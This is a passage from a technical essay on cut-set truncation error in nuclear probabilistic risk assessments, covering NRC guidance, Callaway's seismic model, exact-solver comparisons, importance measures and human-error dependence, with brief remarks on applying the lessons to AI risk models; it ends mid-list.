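The standard has since gone through several editions. ASME (2024) issued the latest in March 2024, revising the 2022 edition. ANS lists among the changes a new section on judging newly developed methods and the removal of Capability Category III, the most demanding of three levels of rigor. But the NRC's endorsement applies to the 2009 edition. In the draft guide *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), NRC staff wrote that they were leaving their earlier endorsement of that edition unchanged. The agency's web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* lists the guide that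 followed, Revision 3, as its guidance on whether a PRA is acceptable.

### What the NRC adds

In that final guide, *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, the NRC staff go through the 2009 standard one requirement at a time and note any clarification or qualification they want. They have "no objection" to QU-B2 or QU-B3. The guide is not a regulation, and a utility may use another method if it can justify doing so.

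The staff also give their own criteria for truncation, without a percentage. The results should be "stable with respect to further reduction in the truncation value", and truncation should not eliminate significant sequences or contributors. The main text of the guide applies the stability condition to "the required results", while a summary table mentions only CDF. The two versions are equivalent for a utility that needs only the total CDF. A utility that uses its PRA to decide which pumps to inspect most often also needs a stable ranking of the pumps, which a stable CDF doesn't guarantee.

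The NRC's glossary defines a significant basic event as one with an FV above 0.005 or a RAW above 2. An event that truncation has removed has an FV of 0 and a RAW of 1, so it does not meet this definition. Analysts can discover that truncation has removed a significant contributor only by lowering the cutoff until the contributor reappears.

The rules for fires are stricter in that they limit the discarded remainder itself. A fire PRA divides the plant into compartments, and analysts may drop those that contribute little. For Capability Category II, the middle level, the NRC wants the dropped compartments together to contribute less than 10% of the total fire CDF. For Category III, the limit is 1%. Analysts can apply these limits because they have an estimate for each compartment before dropping it, whereas a solver discards most cut sets before it has finished building them.

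One documentation requirement, QU-F2, also applies to events whose probabilities are poorly known. It requires analysts to record which equipment or human actions keep accident sequences from being significant. So if a sequence looks harmless only because someone assumed that operators would almost never make a certain mistake, the report should state that assumption. Analysts can do this for a sequence that the model has quantified, but it is much harder for the millions of combinations that a solver drops automatically.

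The NRC also considered the safety guides of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), including SSG-3, its 2010 guide on PRAs for core damage. The NRC describes these guides as consistent with the basic safety principles behind its own guide.

### Callaway's earthquake model

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC asked every US nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard. At Callaway, a single-reactor plant in Missouri, the new estimate of ground motion exceeded the design basis at some frequencies of shaking, so Ameren had to do a seismic PRA. In its 2020 filing, Ameren estimated the plant's seismic CDF at 5.59 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about one core damage accident in 18,000 years.

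Earthquakes vary in strength, so the analysts divided them into ten intervals, G01 to G10, by peak ground acceleration. They solved the model separately for each interval and lowered the cutoff by a factor of ten at a time, as far as their computers allowed. For G02, which covers accelerations from 0.2 to 0.3 times gravity (g), the results were:

| Cutoff (per year) | Cut sets kept | CDF from G02 (per year) | Change |
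|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 50 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 361 | 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ | +51% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1,706 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁶ | +11% |
| 10⁻¹² | 8,796 | 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ | +15% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 43,587 | 2.53 × 10⁻⁶ | +12% |

The list grew almost 900-fold and the frequency more than doubled. The step to 10⁻¹² added more than the step before it, but Jung and colleagues' proposed approximation for the remainder assumes that each step adds less than the last.

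The next table gives the last step for all ten intervals. Its final column covers only the cut sets the analysts could process exactly.

| Interval | Acceleration (g) | Lowest cutoff | CDF (10⁻⁶ per year) | Last change | Last change, exact part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G01 | 0.10–0.20 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.30 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| G02 | 0.20–0.30 | 10⁻¹³ | 2.53 | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| G03 | 0.30–0.40 | 10⁻¹² | 7.38 | 18.5% | 10.0% |
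| G04 | 0.40–0.45 | 10⁻¹² | 6.58 | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| G05 | 0.45–0.50 | 10⁻¹¹ | 7.04 | 18.1% | 5.7% |
| G06 | 0.50–0.55 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.72 | 35.9% | 5.4% |
| G07 | 0.55–0.60 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.85 | 9.4% | 2.6% |
| G08 | 0.60–0.70 | 10⁻⁸ | 6.58 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| G09 | 0.70–0.80 | 10⁻⁸ | 3.95 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| G10 | 0.80–0.90 | 10⁻⁷ | 7.95 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Six of the ten intervals changed by more than 5%. Ameren nevertheless judged the model "sufficiently converged, consistent with the intention of the standard". It argued that the usual 5% figure is difficult to meet for seismic models because they are more complex and run into computing and memory limits. It also argued that meeting the figure is unnecessary for showing that the model is stable.

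### Ameren's case for convergence

Ameren argues that the intervals for weak earthquakes contribute so little that errors in them hardly affect the total. G02 accounts for less than 5% of the seismic CDF, and its 12% rise increased the total by only about 0.5%. For very strong earthquakes, Ameren argues that the cutoff hardly matters because core damage is almost certain if the reactor is running, and finding more ways for it to happen can't raise the probability much further. The last three rows of the table support this, even though their cutoffs are up to a million times higher than the one for G02.

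Neither part covers the middle of the table well. G03 to G07 account for 62% of the seismic CDF, each contributes more than a tenth of it, and all were still rising by 9% to 36% at the last step. Ameren also points out that no single interval had a significant effect on the total. The largest effect, from G06, was about 4%. But the filing also says that the changes can be added up to estimate the change in the total, and the sum rises from 4.97 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.59 × 10⁻⁵ per year, an increase of about 12%, which is more than twice the standard's example.

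Ameren's method of calculating these frequencies gives it a better argument. All the cut sets for one interval include the same earthquake, but the min-cut upper bound treats them as independent, so it counts that earthquake repeatedly. For G10 the bound gives 8.64 × 10⁻³ per year, while the exact figure is 7.95 × 10⁻⁶. To avoid overcounting by a factor of about a thousand, the analysts used ACUBE, a program that calculates the exact probability of a list of cut sets. ACUBE couldn't process the longest lists in full, so the analysts used the min-cut upper bound for the remaining cut sets and added the two results.

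This inflates the changes in the middle intervals. When the cutoff for G06 fell from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, the list grew from 7,148 cut sets to 45,447, and the share processed exactly by ACUBE fell from 42% to 3%. Much of the 36% rise may therefore be overcounting. The exactly processed part rose by only 5.4%, and over all ten intervals it rose by about 4%. Ameren suggests that the model might have converged at a higher cutoff if ACUBE could have processed every cut set.

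The smaller figures don't settle the matter either, because they leave out most of the list. For G02, ACUBE processed about 1,000 cut sets in each of the last two runs, while the list grew by almost 35,000. The exact part gives a minimum for the list's true frequency, because it ignores the other cut sets, and the combined figure gives a maximum, because it overcounts them. Comparing the minimum and maximum at the last two cutoffs gives a range for the true change:

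| | Second-lowest cutoff (10⁻⁶ per year) | Lowest cutoff (10⁻⁶ per year) | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| G02 | 2.22 to 2.26 | 2.43 to 2.53 | 8% to 14% |
| G06 | 5.57 to 5.68 | 5.87 to 7.72 | 3% to 39% |
| All ten intervals | 47.4 to 49.7 | 49.3 to 55.9 | 0% to 18% |

G02 had not converged to within 5% on any reading. The published numbers for the total are consistent with almost perfect convergence and also with a change of 18%.

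Other uncertainties in the model are much larger than this. Ameren's analysis puts the 5th percentile of the seismic CDF at 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year and the 95th at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, 65 times higher. An extra 12% makes little difference to a rough estimate of how often an earthquake would damage the core. It matters more when compared with the effects of other assumptions Ameren tested. Doubling the time equipment must keep working, from 24 to 48 hours, raised the CDF by 2.7%. Giving optimistic credit for the plant's portable emergency equipment lowered it by 11.5%, about as much as moving the cutoff by one decade changed it.

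### Large releases from Callaway

The results for LERF are harder to defend, because ACUBE processed every cut set exactly, so overcounting can't explain the changes. The last reduction in the cutoff raised LERF by 49% for G02, 50% for G03, 38% for G04 and 50% for G05. The LERF intervals have different widths from the CDF ones. Over all the intervals, the last reductions raised total LERF by about 11%, to 2.90 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The 11% is a minimum, because the filing gives results at only one cutoff for the four strongest intervals.

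G03 behaved much like the artificial example in which a model passes the decade test while missing most of its risk. Lowering the cutoff from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ raised the number of cut sets from two to four and the frequency by 8%. The next step added 290 cut sets and raised the frequency by 50%, so an analyst who took the 8% rise as a sign that the model was close to converging would have been wrong. In G05, a single step increased the number of cut sets from two to 1,934.

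### Why ordinary failures are easier to truncate

Most PRAs start with internal events, meaning accidents that begin with equipment failures, human errors or a loss of outside power. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* (Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) analyzed internal events at a reference plant with two pressurized-water reactors. It found a CDF of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year for one reactor, close to Callaway's figure for earthquakes.

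The risk is much more concentrated, however. The ten largest cut sets account for about 37% of the CDF, and the smallest of the ten has a frequency of 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ per year. There are 3,188 significant cut sets, mostly those that together make up 95% of the total. Apart from the top ten, they average about 10⁻⁸ per year, so a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹ would be about a thousandth of that average. In the emergency power model of Bouissou and colleagues, which also covers ordinary equipment failures, truncation removed very little of the total.

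The difference comes from the probabilities of the basic events. In the reference plant, a diesel generator fails to keep running about 3% of the time, and one circuit breaker fails to open about 0.5% of the time. Each additional failure makes a cut set tens or hundreds of times less likely, so cut sets with many failures are soon negligible. A strong earthquake can raise many failure probabilities to 10% or 50% at once. Each additional failure then reduces a cut set's frequency much less, and huge numbers of cut sets fall just above and below the cutoff.

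An AI risk model could resemble either plant. If the modelers think most safeguards fail often, it will have Callaway's problem, and the decade test will show that the total has not settled. If they give every safeguard a low failure probability, the total will probably settle quickly, even if those probabilities are wrong.

### Rankings when the total is stable

The NRC's thresholds for significance are much finer than a 5% test of the total. An event counts as significant if its cut sets contribute more than 0.5% of the risk (an FV above 0.005). Hunter and colleagues list 69 such events, and about 50 of them have an FV below 0.05. Truncation could remove every cut set containing any one of those 50 events, and the total would still change by less than 5%.

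RAW is more sensitive still. For an event with probability b, the definitions of the two measures give:

RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − b)/b

An unlikely event can therefore have a very small FV and a very large RAW. The last column below applies the formula to four of the events that Hunter and colleagues list:

| Event | Probability | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator A fails to keep running | 3.3 × 10⁻² | 0.118 | 4.5 |
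| Two switchyard breakers both fail to open, from a common cause | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.190 | 540 |
| Diesel fuel pumps all fail to start, from a common cause | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.005 | 150 |
| Auxiliary feedwater pumps all stop, from a common cause | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.006 | 370 |

If truncation removed every cut set containing the feedwater pump event, the CDF would fall by only 0.6%, but the event's RAW would drop from about 370 to 1. The event's RAW exceeds the threshold of 2 once its FV passes about 0.000016, roughly 3,000 times smaller than a 5% change in the CDF.

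To find a component's importance for large releases, Callaway's analysts multiplied its capacity to withstand shaking by a million, which makes it practically unbreakable. They then put the new failure probabilities into the existing cut sets and recalculated LERF. Failure of the soil under the plant has an FV of 19.5%, and failure of the steam generator supports has an FV of 19.4%. Because the method reuses the existing cut sets, a component whose cut sets were all below the cutoff would get an FV of zero, whatever its capacity. The list for one interval grew from two cut sets to 1,934 in a single step, so it is hard to know how the ranking would look with a cutoff one decade lower.

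A direct test would be to recalculate the importance measures, as well as the total, at each cutoff and check that no event crosses a threshold. This would catch many of these cases but take more computing. It would still miss a group of cut sets more than one decade below the cutoff.

### Errors in the probabilities

The decade test also takes every probability as given. The largest cut set that Hunter and colleagues found depends on one of the least certain numbers in their model. In that cut set, all six of the plant's service water pumps fail from a common cause, which Hunter and colleagues estimate happens 3.03 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. Seals on the reactor coolant pumps then fail with a probability of 0.2, and the plant has lost the systems that could replace the leaking water. This cut set contributes 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents per year, 9.5% of the total.

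Nobody has a record of six such pumps failing together. The estimate comes from a data set with only 15 common-cause failures of running pumps, one of which definitely involved three pumps. Hunter and colleagues extrapolated from these failures to six pumps and call the result highly uncertain.

Suppose the analysts had treated the six failures as independent and given each a probability of 1%. The product would be 10⁻¹², or 2 × 10⁻¹³ with the seal failure included. A cutoff of 10⁻¹² would then remove the largest cut set in the model. Lowering the cutoff to 10⁻¹³ would restore it, but at a frequency too low to visibly change the total, so the model would pass the decade test with about a tenth of its risk missing.

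Multiplying average probabilities can underestimate a cut set's probability, even when each average is correct. This happens when several events rely on the same uncertain estimate, because an error in that estimate moves them all in the same direction. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and the NRC wants them to account for it in the average CDF when it is significant. Suppose three similar components share one unknown failure probability with an average of 10⁻⁴. Its uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution common in PRA, with a 95th percentile ten times the median. Multiplying the averages gives 10⁻¹², but the average of the product is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A cutoff of 10⁻¹¹ applied to the multiplied averages would drop the cut set, even though its true average is about 36 times the cutoff. Three guesses by the same expert about similar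 AI failures could be correlated in this way.

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about a model and gives separate procedures for each. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of the model's inputs, model uncertainty concerns the assumptions behind it, and completeness uncertainty concerns what it leaves out. Truncation can turn parameter uncertainty into something like completeness uncertainty. If the probability assigned to an event is too low, the solver may drop every cut set containing that event, and the results are then the same as if the analyst had never thought of it.

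## Experiments comparing truncated results with exact ones

The decade test compares one truncated result with another, and both can be wrong in the same way. A stronger test is to solve the same model exactly, with a BDD, and compare the answer with the cut-set software's. Few people have managed this with a full nuclear model. They found errors ranging from 0.03% to a factor of ten, and rankings sometimes changed even when the total was right.

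Comparing a truncated result with an exact one measures only the net error, so the difference can be small even when two large errors cancel. To isolate the truncation error, an analyst would also have to calculate the exact probability of the retained cut sets and subtract it from the exact probability for the full tree.

### 181 accident sequences at a Japanese plant

In *Can we trust PRA?*, Epstein and Rauzy (2005) published one of the first comparisons. Their model is an event tree of what could happen at a Japanese plant after a loss of outside power. An event tree is a diagram that branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails, and each path through it is an accident sequence. Of the 181 sequences, 171 end in core damage. The largest sequences have about 1,700 basic events. *A Short History of Open PSA* (Epstein, 2010) lists the programs they used, including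 RiskSpectrum for the cut sets and Aralia for the BDDs.

Epstein gave the results to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers in 2007. The cut-set figure was too low for 53 sequences and too high for the other 128. In nine cases it was too low by 50% to 100%. Ranking the sequences by frequency also gave a different order.

Epstein and Rauzy point out two causes besides truncation. The cut-set method overcounts when it adds up probabilities, and it does not fully account for the systems that work in a given sequence. Both errors can only raise a result, so each of the 53 low results must have lost something to truncation, provided both programs solved the model correctly. Truncation may also have removed risk from some of the other 128 sequences, where larger errors in the opposite direction would have hidden the loss.

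Knudsen, Smith and Calley (2022), in *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models*, give a small example in which ignoring the probability that a system works nearly triples the calculated probability of one sequence. In that sequence, one safety system works and two others fail. By default, SAPHIRE removes any cut set that would also make the working system fail, but it doesn't multiply the rest by the probability that the system works. This leaves one cut set, {B, E, F}, which has a probability of 0.027 when every event has a probability of 0.3. The working system works only if none of A, C and D occurs, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343. The exact answer is therefore 0.027 × 0.343, or 0.0093.

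Over all the damage sequences in the example, the default method gives 0.944 per year and the exact method gives 0.710. The difference isn't due to truncation, since the example involves none, or to overcounting, since using a BDD to add up the default cut sets still gives 0.944. Knudsen and colleagues correct most of the error by multiplying each sequence's cut sets by the probability that the systems assumed to work in that sequence do work, which gives 0.723. With event probabilities of 0.001, the correction factor in the first example would be 0.997 instead of 0.343, so the error is small for ordinary equipment failures but large for earthquakes.

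The percentages for the Japanese plant may also look worse than they are. John Stetkar, a member of the advisory committee, asked whether 15 sequences with errors of 100% to 300% had very low frequencies. A sequence only a few times more frequent than the cutoff can have a large percentage error without affecting any decision. Epstein thought the cutoff had been about 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻¹², but he couldn't remember the sequences' frequencies and referred Stetkar to the published paper.

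### Epstein's other cases

Epstein also described a US plant model with 136 sequences, 95 of them ending in core damage. His group took the largest core damage sequence and reduced the fault tree to the parts belonging to that sequence. The plant's own software had produced 462 cut sets for it. The group then used a different algorithm to solve the tree to increasing depths until they got the same 462. They needed only four of the tree's 133 levels. About 95% of the gates and 96% of the basic events did not contribute to the result.

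An analyst working from the saved list could therefore learn nothing about 96% of the events in the tree. The result may still have been right, because a few components can dominate the risk at a real plant.

The frequencies are harder to interpret. The rare-event sum appears in the hearing transcript as "seven eight negative six", which is probably a mishearing of "seven E negative six", or 7 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The BDD gave 4 × 10⁻⁶. Epstein's description suggests that the BDD covered only the top four levels, in which case the gap comes from overcounting rather than truncation. His group also calculated an upper bound on the total frequency of everything the solver had discarded, and it was larger than 4 × 10⁻⁶. The true frequency could therefore be anywhere from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to more than twice that. Bounds of this kind are often far too high, so a large truncation error was possible but not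 demonstrated.

The clearest truncation error was for Seabrook's service water system, where the sum of 101 retained cut sets underestimated the risk tenfold. Adding cut set probabilities can overcount but not undercount, so truncation must have removed at least nine-tenths of the risk. The hearing transcript doesn't give the cutoff, so it is unclear whether a decade test would have revealed the problem.

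In another case, the total core damage frequency (CDF) was right but the frequencies of individual sequences were wrong. Epstein's group solved one of the NRC's own plant models, known as SPAR models, with both SAPHIRE and a BDD. Many of the sequences had different frequencies in the two solutions, some higher and some lower, and their ranking changed. Yet the two CDFs were so close that they "might as well have been the same", as Epstein put it. Epstein knew of no mathematical reason for the agreement and called it fortuitous. A utility that checked only its CDF would have missed the errors and might have worked on the wrong sequence first.

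Epstein also mentioned "big differences" in a check of NASA's risk assessment for the Mars Exploration Rover, but was not free to give details.

### The Leibstadt model

Truncation did much better in the experiment with the most carefully prepared model. Nusbaumer (2007), in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, solved parts of the model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland exactly and compared them with RiskSpectrum's results. The cutoff was 10⁻¹⁴, and the program could save up to ten million cut sets. These are the results for ordinary equipment failures:

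| What fails | Basic events | Cut-set result | Exact result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure core spray | 569 | 2.50 × 10⁻² | 2.50 × 10⁻² | 0.03% |
| Two trains of residual heat removal | 1,946 | 7.83 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.77 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.72% |
| All emergency core cooling | 3,650 | 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.20 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.05% |

All three cut-set results are too high, so overcounting outweighed truncation. The results are good evidence that a very low cutoff works for ordinary failures. In the last row, the cutoff is less than a millionth of the total. The experiment doesn't show how the same model would behave with the higher cutoffs that analysts use when time or memory runs short.

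Nusbaumer found that the cut-set method failed for earthquakes, where the probabilities are much higher and the rare-event sum overcounts heavily. He also warned that Leibstadt was an unusually favorable test because its modelers knew about the overcounting and had kept high probabilities to a minimum. In other plants' models, he had often seen events with a probability of 0.9, which analysts used to switch off part of the tree, and even "probabilities" of 24 or 365, entered as a numerical trick.

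Exact benchmarks like these take a lot of computation. With a simple ordering of the events, Nusbaumer's program needed a diagram of 306,339 nodes for one heat removal train and couldn't convert the emergency cooling model at all. A better ordering reduced the train's diagram to 3,117 nodes. The program could then convert the full emergency cooling model, which took 11 hours and produced a diagram of nearly 1.8 million nodes.

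### What a handful of models can establish

One model with a large error disproves the claim that truncated results are always accurate, but it doesn't show how common such errors are. Epstein and Rauzy warn against drawing definite conclusions from a single test case, though they think one is enough to "ring the alarm bell". By 2007 Epstein had looked closely at 50 or 60 models and believed that accuracy depended entirely on how each one was built. In some, the importance measures from cut sets were very inaccurate, and in others they matched the exact values. He had ideas about why but wasn't ready to publish them.

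Researchers can only check truncated results against exact ones in models that they can solve exactly, and *A Modern Fairy Tale* concedes that an exact solution is impossible for the most important fault trees. Analysts are also likely to truncate those trees most heavily, so the comparisons may miss the worst errors.

On the other side, Epstein had reasons to look for failures. In *What's Wrong with the Fault-Tree Linking Approach for Complex PRA Models?*, Epstein and Wakefield (2011) acknowledge a clear bias toward a rival method that relies more on large event trees. Epstein also called RISKMAN, a program that uses the rival method, his own code. This is a reason to check the Seabrook and SPAR results independently, but it doesn't affect the logic of the 53 low sequences.

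Like the decade test, these experiments do not check the input probabilities, so the exact and cut-set programs can produce the same wrong answer. But the exact solution still includes every event, so an analyst who later corrects a guessed probability can see how the result changes.

### Rankings that keep changing

Importance measures need a lower cutoff than the total. Epstein told the NRC advisers that Nicolas Duflot's doctoral work on a French reference model had found that a cutoff could be good enough for CDF while the importance measures were still "chaotic". Their values and the order of the events changed at each new cutoff. Epstein and Rauzy also found errors in component rankings for the Japanese plant, though these errors were less serious than those in the sequence frequencies.

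Čepin (2005), in *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment*, developed a method for choosing the cutoff and concluded that models with more basic events need lower cutoffs than the guidance of the time recommended. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a cut set has three events, each with a probability of 10⁻³, so the cut set's probability is 10⁻⁹. An analyst then adds detail by replacing each event with ten separate causes, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The one cut set becomes 1,000 cut sets with a probability of 10⁻¹² each. They still total 10⁻⁹, but a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹, which kept the original cut set, drops all of them.

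The NRC's guide RG 1.174 helps its staff judge whether a proposed change to a plant would raise the risk too much. Čepin also warns that a change may look acceptable under this guide with one cutoff and unacceptable with a lower one.

For example, the common-cause failure of the auxiliary feedwater pumps in Hunter and colleagues' reference plant has an FV of 0.006. If a change in maintenance made this failure ten times as likely, the CDF would rise by 9 × 0.006, or about 5%, which is roughly 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If truncation had removed the failure's cut sets, the same calculation on the saved list would give no increase.

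### A separate test for each cut set

An analyst could lower the cutoff until the importance measures settle, but the list might become too long to use. The 2009 method of Duflot and colleagues is more selective. Its absolute threshold applies to a cut set's ordinary probability, and its relative threshold to what they call the potential probability. The natural reading of that term is the probability the cut set would have if one of its events were certain. Read this way, the rule works as follows:

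1. Multiply the probabilities of all the events in the cut set. If the product is above the absolute threshold, keep the cut set.
2. Otherwise, set its least likely event to 1 and multiply again. This is the largest value the cut set can reach when any one of its events becomes certain.
3. Compare the new product with a chosen fraction of the total risk. Keep the cut set if it is above that fraction, and drop it if not.

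Take a model with a total of 10⁻⁵, an absolute threshold of 10⁻⁹ and a relative threshold of 1% of the total, or 10⁻⁷:

| Event probabilities | Ordinary product | Product with the least likely event certain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | not needed | keep |
| 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | keep |
| 10⁻², five times | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | drop |

The rule drops the five-event cut set, although it is ten times as probable as the pair above it, because making any one of its events certain would raise the risk little. The rare event in the pair, by contrast, has a RAW of about 11. An analyst using an ordinary cutoff would have to lower it to 10⁻¹¹ to keep the pair, and would then also keep every five-event cut set like the one in the last row. By dropping those sets, the method can reach the same accuracy with a much shorter list.

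The solver could apply this rule to partial cut sets. Adding an event can't raise either product, so if a partial cut set fails both tests, every cut set built from it will too.

With a 1% threshold, each dropped cut set lowers an event's RAW by at most about 0.01. But the rule doesn't limit how many cut sets are dropped, and dropping a thousand that contain the same event could lower its RAW by about 10.

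The second test is useful for guessed probabilities because it leaves out the lowest probability in the cut set. If a single guess is too low and the other events are well understood, the cut set stays on the list however low that guess is. This protection can fail when a cut set contains two low guesses. Suppose two events have guessed probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and a third has a well-measured probability of 0.01. Setting one guess to 1 gives a product of only 10⁻⁸, so the rule drops the cut set.

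### When small errors don't matter

George Apostolakis, who chaired the 2007 hearing, asked early on whether he really cared about the top 100 cut sets. Epstein answered, "Yes, I think so", before presenting the cases above. Later Apostolakis said that if the exact result was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and somebody found 3 × 10⁻⁵, "we don't care". Epstein replied that he was worried instead about programs that could give 10⁻⁴ on one run and 10⁻¹⁰ on another with the same inputs.

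Apostolakis's position is strong for most decisions plant engineers make. As long as the solver keeps at least 100 cut sets, truncation can't remove any of the top 100 or change their order, because every cut set it drops is less probable than every one it keeps. Where a few cut sets dominate, as in Hunter and colleagues' reference plant, reading the top of the list is a sensible way to decide what to fix. A 5% numerical error, as at Leibstadt, is also trivial beside a 65-fold uncertainty range like Callaway's.

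The argument is weaker when the risk is spread over many small cut sets. In the earlier example with a million discarded cut sets, the top 100 contain less than 1% of the risk. The argument is also weaker for deciding whether a plant can safely relax maintenance of a component that appears nowhere near the top. And if the guessed probability of an AI failure is too low, a cut set that includes the failure can be left out of the top 100 even if it is one of the most likely to happen.

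When a RAW value matters, the practical remedy, which Weglian teaches, is to solve the model again with the event's probability set to 1. The cutoff can stay the same. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵, this makes each of its cut sets 100,000 times as probable during the solution, which affects them in the same way as lowering the cutoff by that factor.

Weglian adds that the analyst should remove any cut sets that are no longer minimal. If C is certain, for example, the cut set {C, D} reduces to {D}, which makes a second cut set {D, E} redundant.

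If each solution took a minute, solving the Leibstadt cooling model once for each of its 3,650 events would take about two and a half days on one processor, and much less on several. Analysts could therefore check every RAW in many models, even if they wouldn't want to after each small revision.

However, the remedy tests only one event at a time. In the earlier example, a cut set combines two guesses of 10⁻⁶ with a third event at 0.01, in a model with a total risk of 10⁻⁵. Making one guessed event certain adds 10⁻⁸ to the total, so its RAW is 1.001 and it seems harmless. Making both certain raises the total to about 0.01, a thousand times the original figure. Checking every pair of events in the Leibstadt model would mean solving it 6.7 million times, which would take more than 12 years at one minute each. An analyst would have to choose which pairs to test, and could not use the saved list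 to find pairs it had left out.

### Newer exact and hybrid solvers

Recent work on commercial software has focused on adding up the cut-set list more accurately. RiskSpectrum's hybrid method, described earlier, divides the list into a BDD part and an approximate part. According to Bäckström and colleagues, the program first estimates the total with the min-cut upper bound, then sets the dividing point as a percentage of that total.

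The hybrid method can go wrong when the model contains mutually exclusive events, such as two maintenance outages that the plant's rules forbid at the same time. If such events appear in both parts of the list, the program can't use its usual formula to combine the results, so it adds them. Suppose the BDD part has a probability of 0.7 and the approximate part 0.6. The usual formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.88, but adding them gives 1.3, which is impossible for a probability. In these cases the hybrid method can be less accurate than the min-cut upper bound alone.

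The 2026 fix groups less probable cut sets into blocks according to which mutually exclusive events they contain. The program then attaches each block to the matching branch of the BDD, so it doesn't add the results of situations that can't occur together. It still handles a small remainder of cut sets the old way to keep the calculation fast. Bäckström and colleagues support the change with algebraic examples. They also acknowledge that precision is not extremely important in the worst cases, where an earthquake is strong enough to make the probability of core damage 0.8 or more.

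*Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) discusses how to estimate FV importance when a BDD quantifies the cut-set list. If FV is defined by subtraction, the BDD can provide it directly from the total with the event's probability set to zero. If FV is defined by division, the program needs the combined probability of only the cut sets that contain the event, which requires a separate calculation for each event.

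Other research works on the full fault tree instead of a saved list. *Coupling decomposition and truncation for the analysis of complex fault trees* describes estimating truncation error as a problem that still has no satisfactory solution. It starts from a method that splits a large tree into simpler, mutually exclusive trees, such as one in which a chosen event occurs and one in which it doesn't. The method keeps splitting until each tree is small enough to solve exactly. In theory this works for a tree of any size, but it generally takes too long, so the paper combines it with truncation.

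Splitting makes the error easier to limit. The cases don't overlap, so an analyst who discards one loses at most its probability.

An analyst could also split the tree into cases, each fixing every event with a guessed probability as either occurring or not. Ten such events would give up to 1,024 cases. The solver would apply its cutoff within each case, using only the better-known probabilities. The guesses would be used only at the end, to weight the cases when adding them up, so changing a guess would not require a new list of cut sets.

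## How nuclear analysts protect poorly known events from truncation

Nuclear PRAs also contain guesses. Plants keep failure records for pumps and valves, but core damage accidents are too rare to show how often operators make a given mistake during one. The software in a digital protection system may never have failed in service. For operator errors, analysts enter deliberately high probabilities while the solver builds the list of cut sets, then replace them with realistic ones. This keeps the solver from dropping cut sets because a guess was too low.

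### Errors that make other errors likelier

A control room crew that misreads an accident may fail at several tasks for the same reason. *Optimization of Initial Value Settings for Human Error Probability* (Kanda, Ihara and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Shimane Unit 2, a Japanese reactor. Two operator errors have probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, so their joint probability is 10⁻⁷ if they are independent. If the first error makes the second much more likely, the joint probability could be 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 5,000 times higher. A solver that multiplies the individual probabilities would compare 10⁻⁷ with the cutoff even if the errors were dependent.

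The correct figure is the probability of the first error times the probability of the second given the first. Analysts commonly estimate that second factor by choosing one of five levels of dependence. Jung, Park and colleagues (2021), in *How to incorporate human failure event recovery into minimal cut set generation*, list the formulas, in which P is the second error's ordinary probability:

| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | If P = 0.001 |
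|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

The formulas come from a 1983 NRC handbook. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) calls their basis "obscure". To choose a level of dependence, analysts ask whether the same crew performs both actions, whether both respond to the same alarms or readings, how close together the actions come, and how much stress the crew is under. In the NRC's newer, more detailed method, IDHEAS-DEP, analysts first sort pairs of errors into independent, completely dependent and in between. For those in between, they can use a rough screening value or work out in detail how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action.

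Under the older formulas, even low dependence gives the second error a probability of at least one in twenty, so guessing far too low for that error does little harm. Lowering the guess from 0.001 to 0.00001 changes the result only from 0.051 to 0.050. But an analyst can apply the formulas only to cut sets that truncation has not removed.

### Solving with high starting values

Three requirements in the 2009 edition of the PRA standard cover cut sets with several human errors. Under QU-C1, analysts look for these cut sets by solving the model with human error probabilities high enough that the cut sets aren't truncated. Under QU-C2, they assess how far the errors depend on each other. Under HR-G7, they "calculate a joint probability that reflects that dependence".

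Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues (2014), in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, describe how to do this with EPRI's software:

1. Set the probability of every operator error after the start of an accident to 1.
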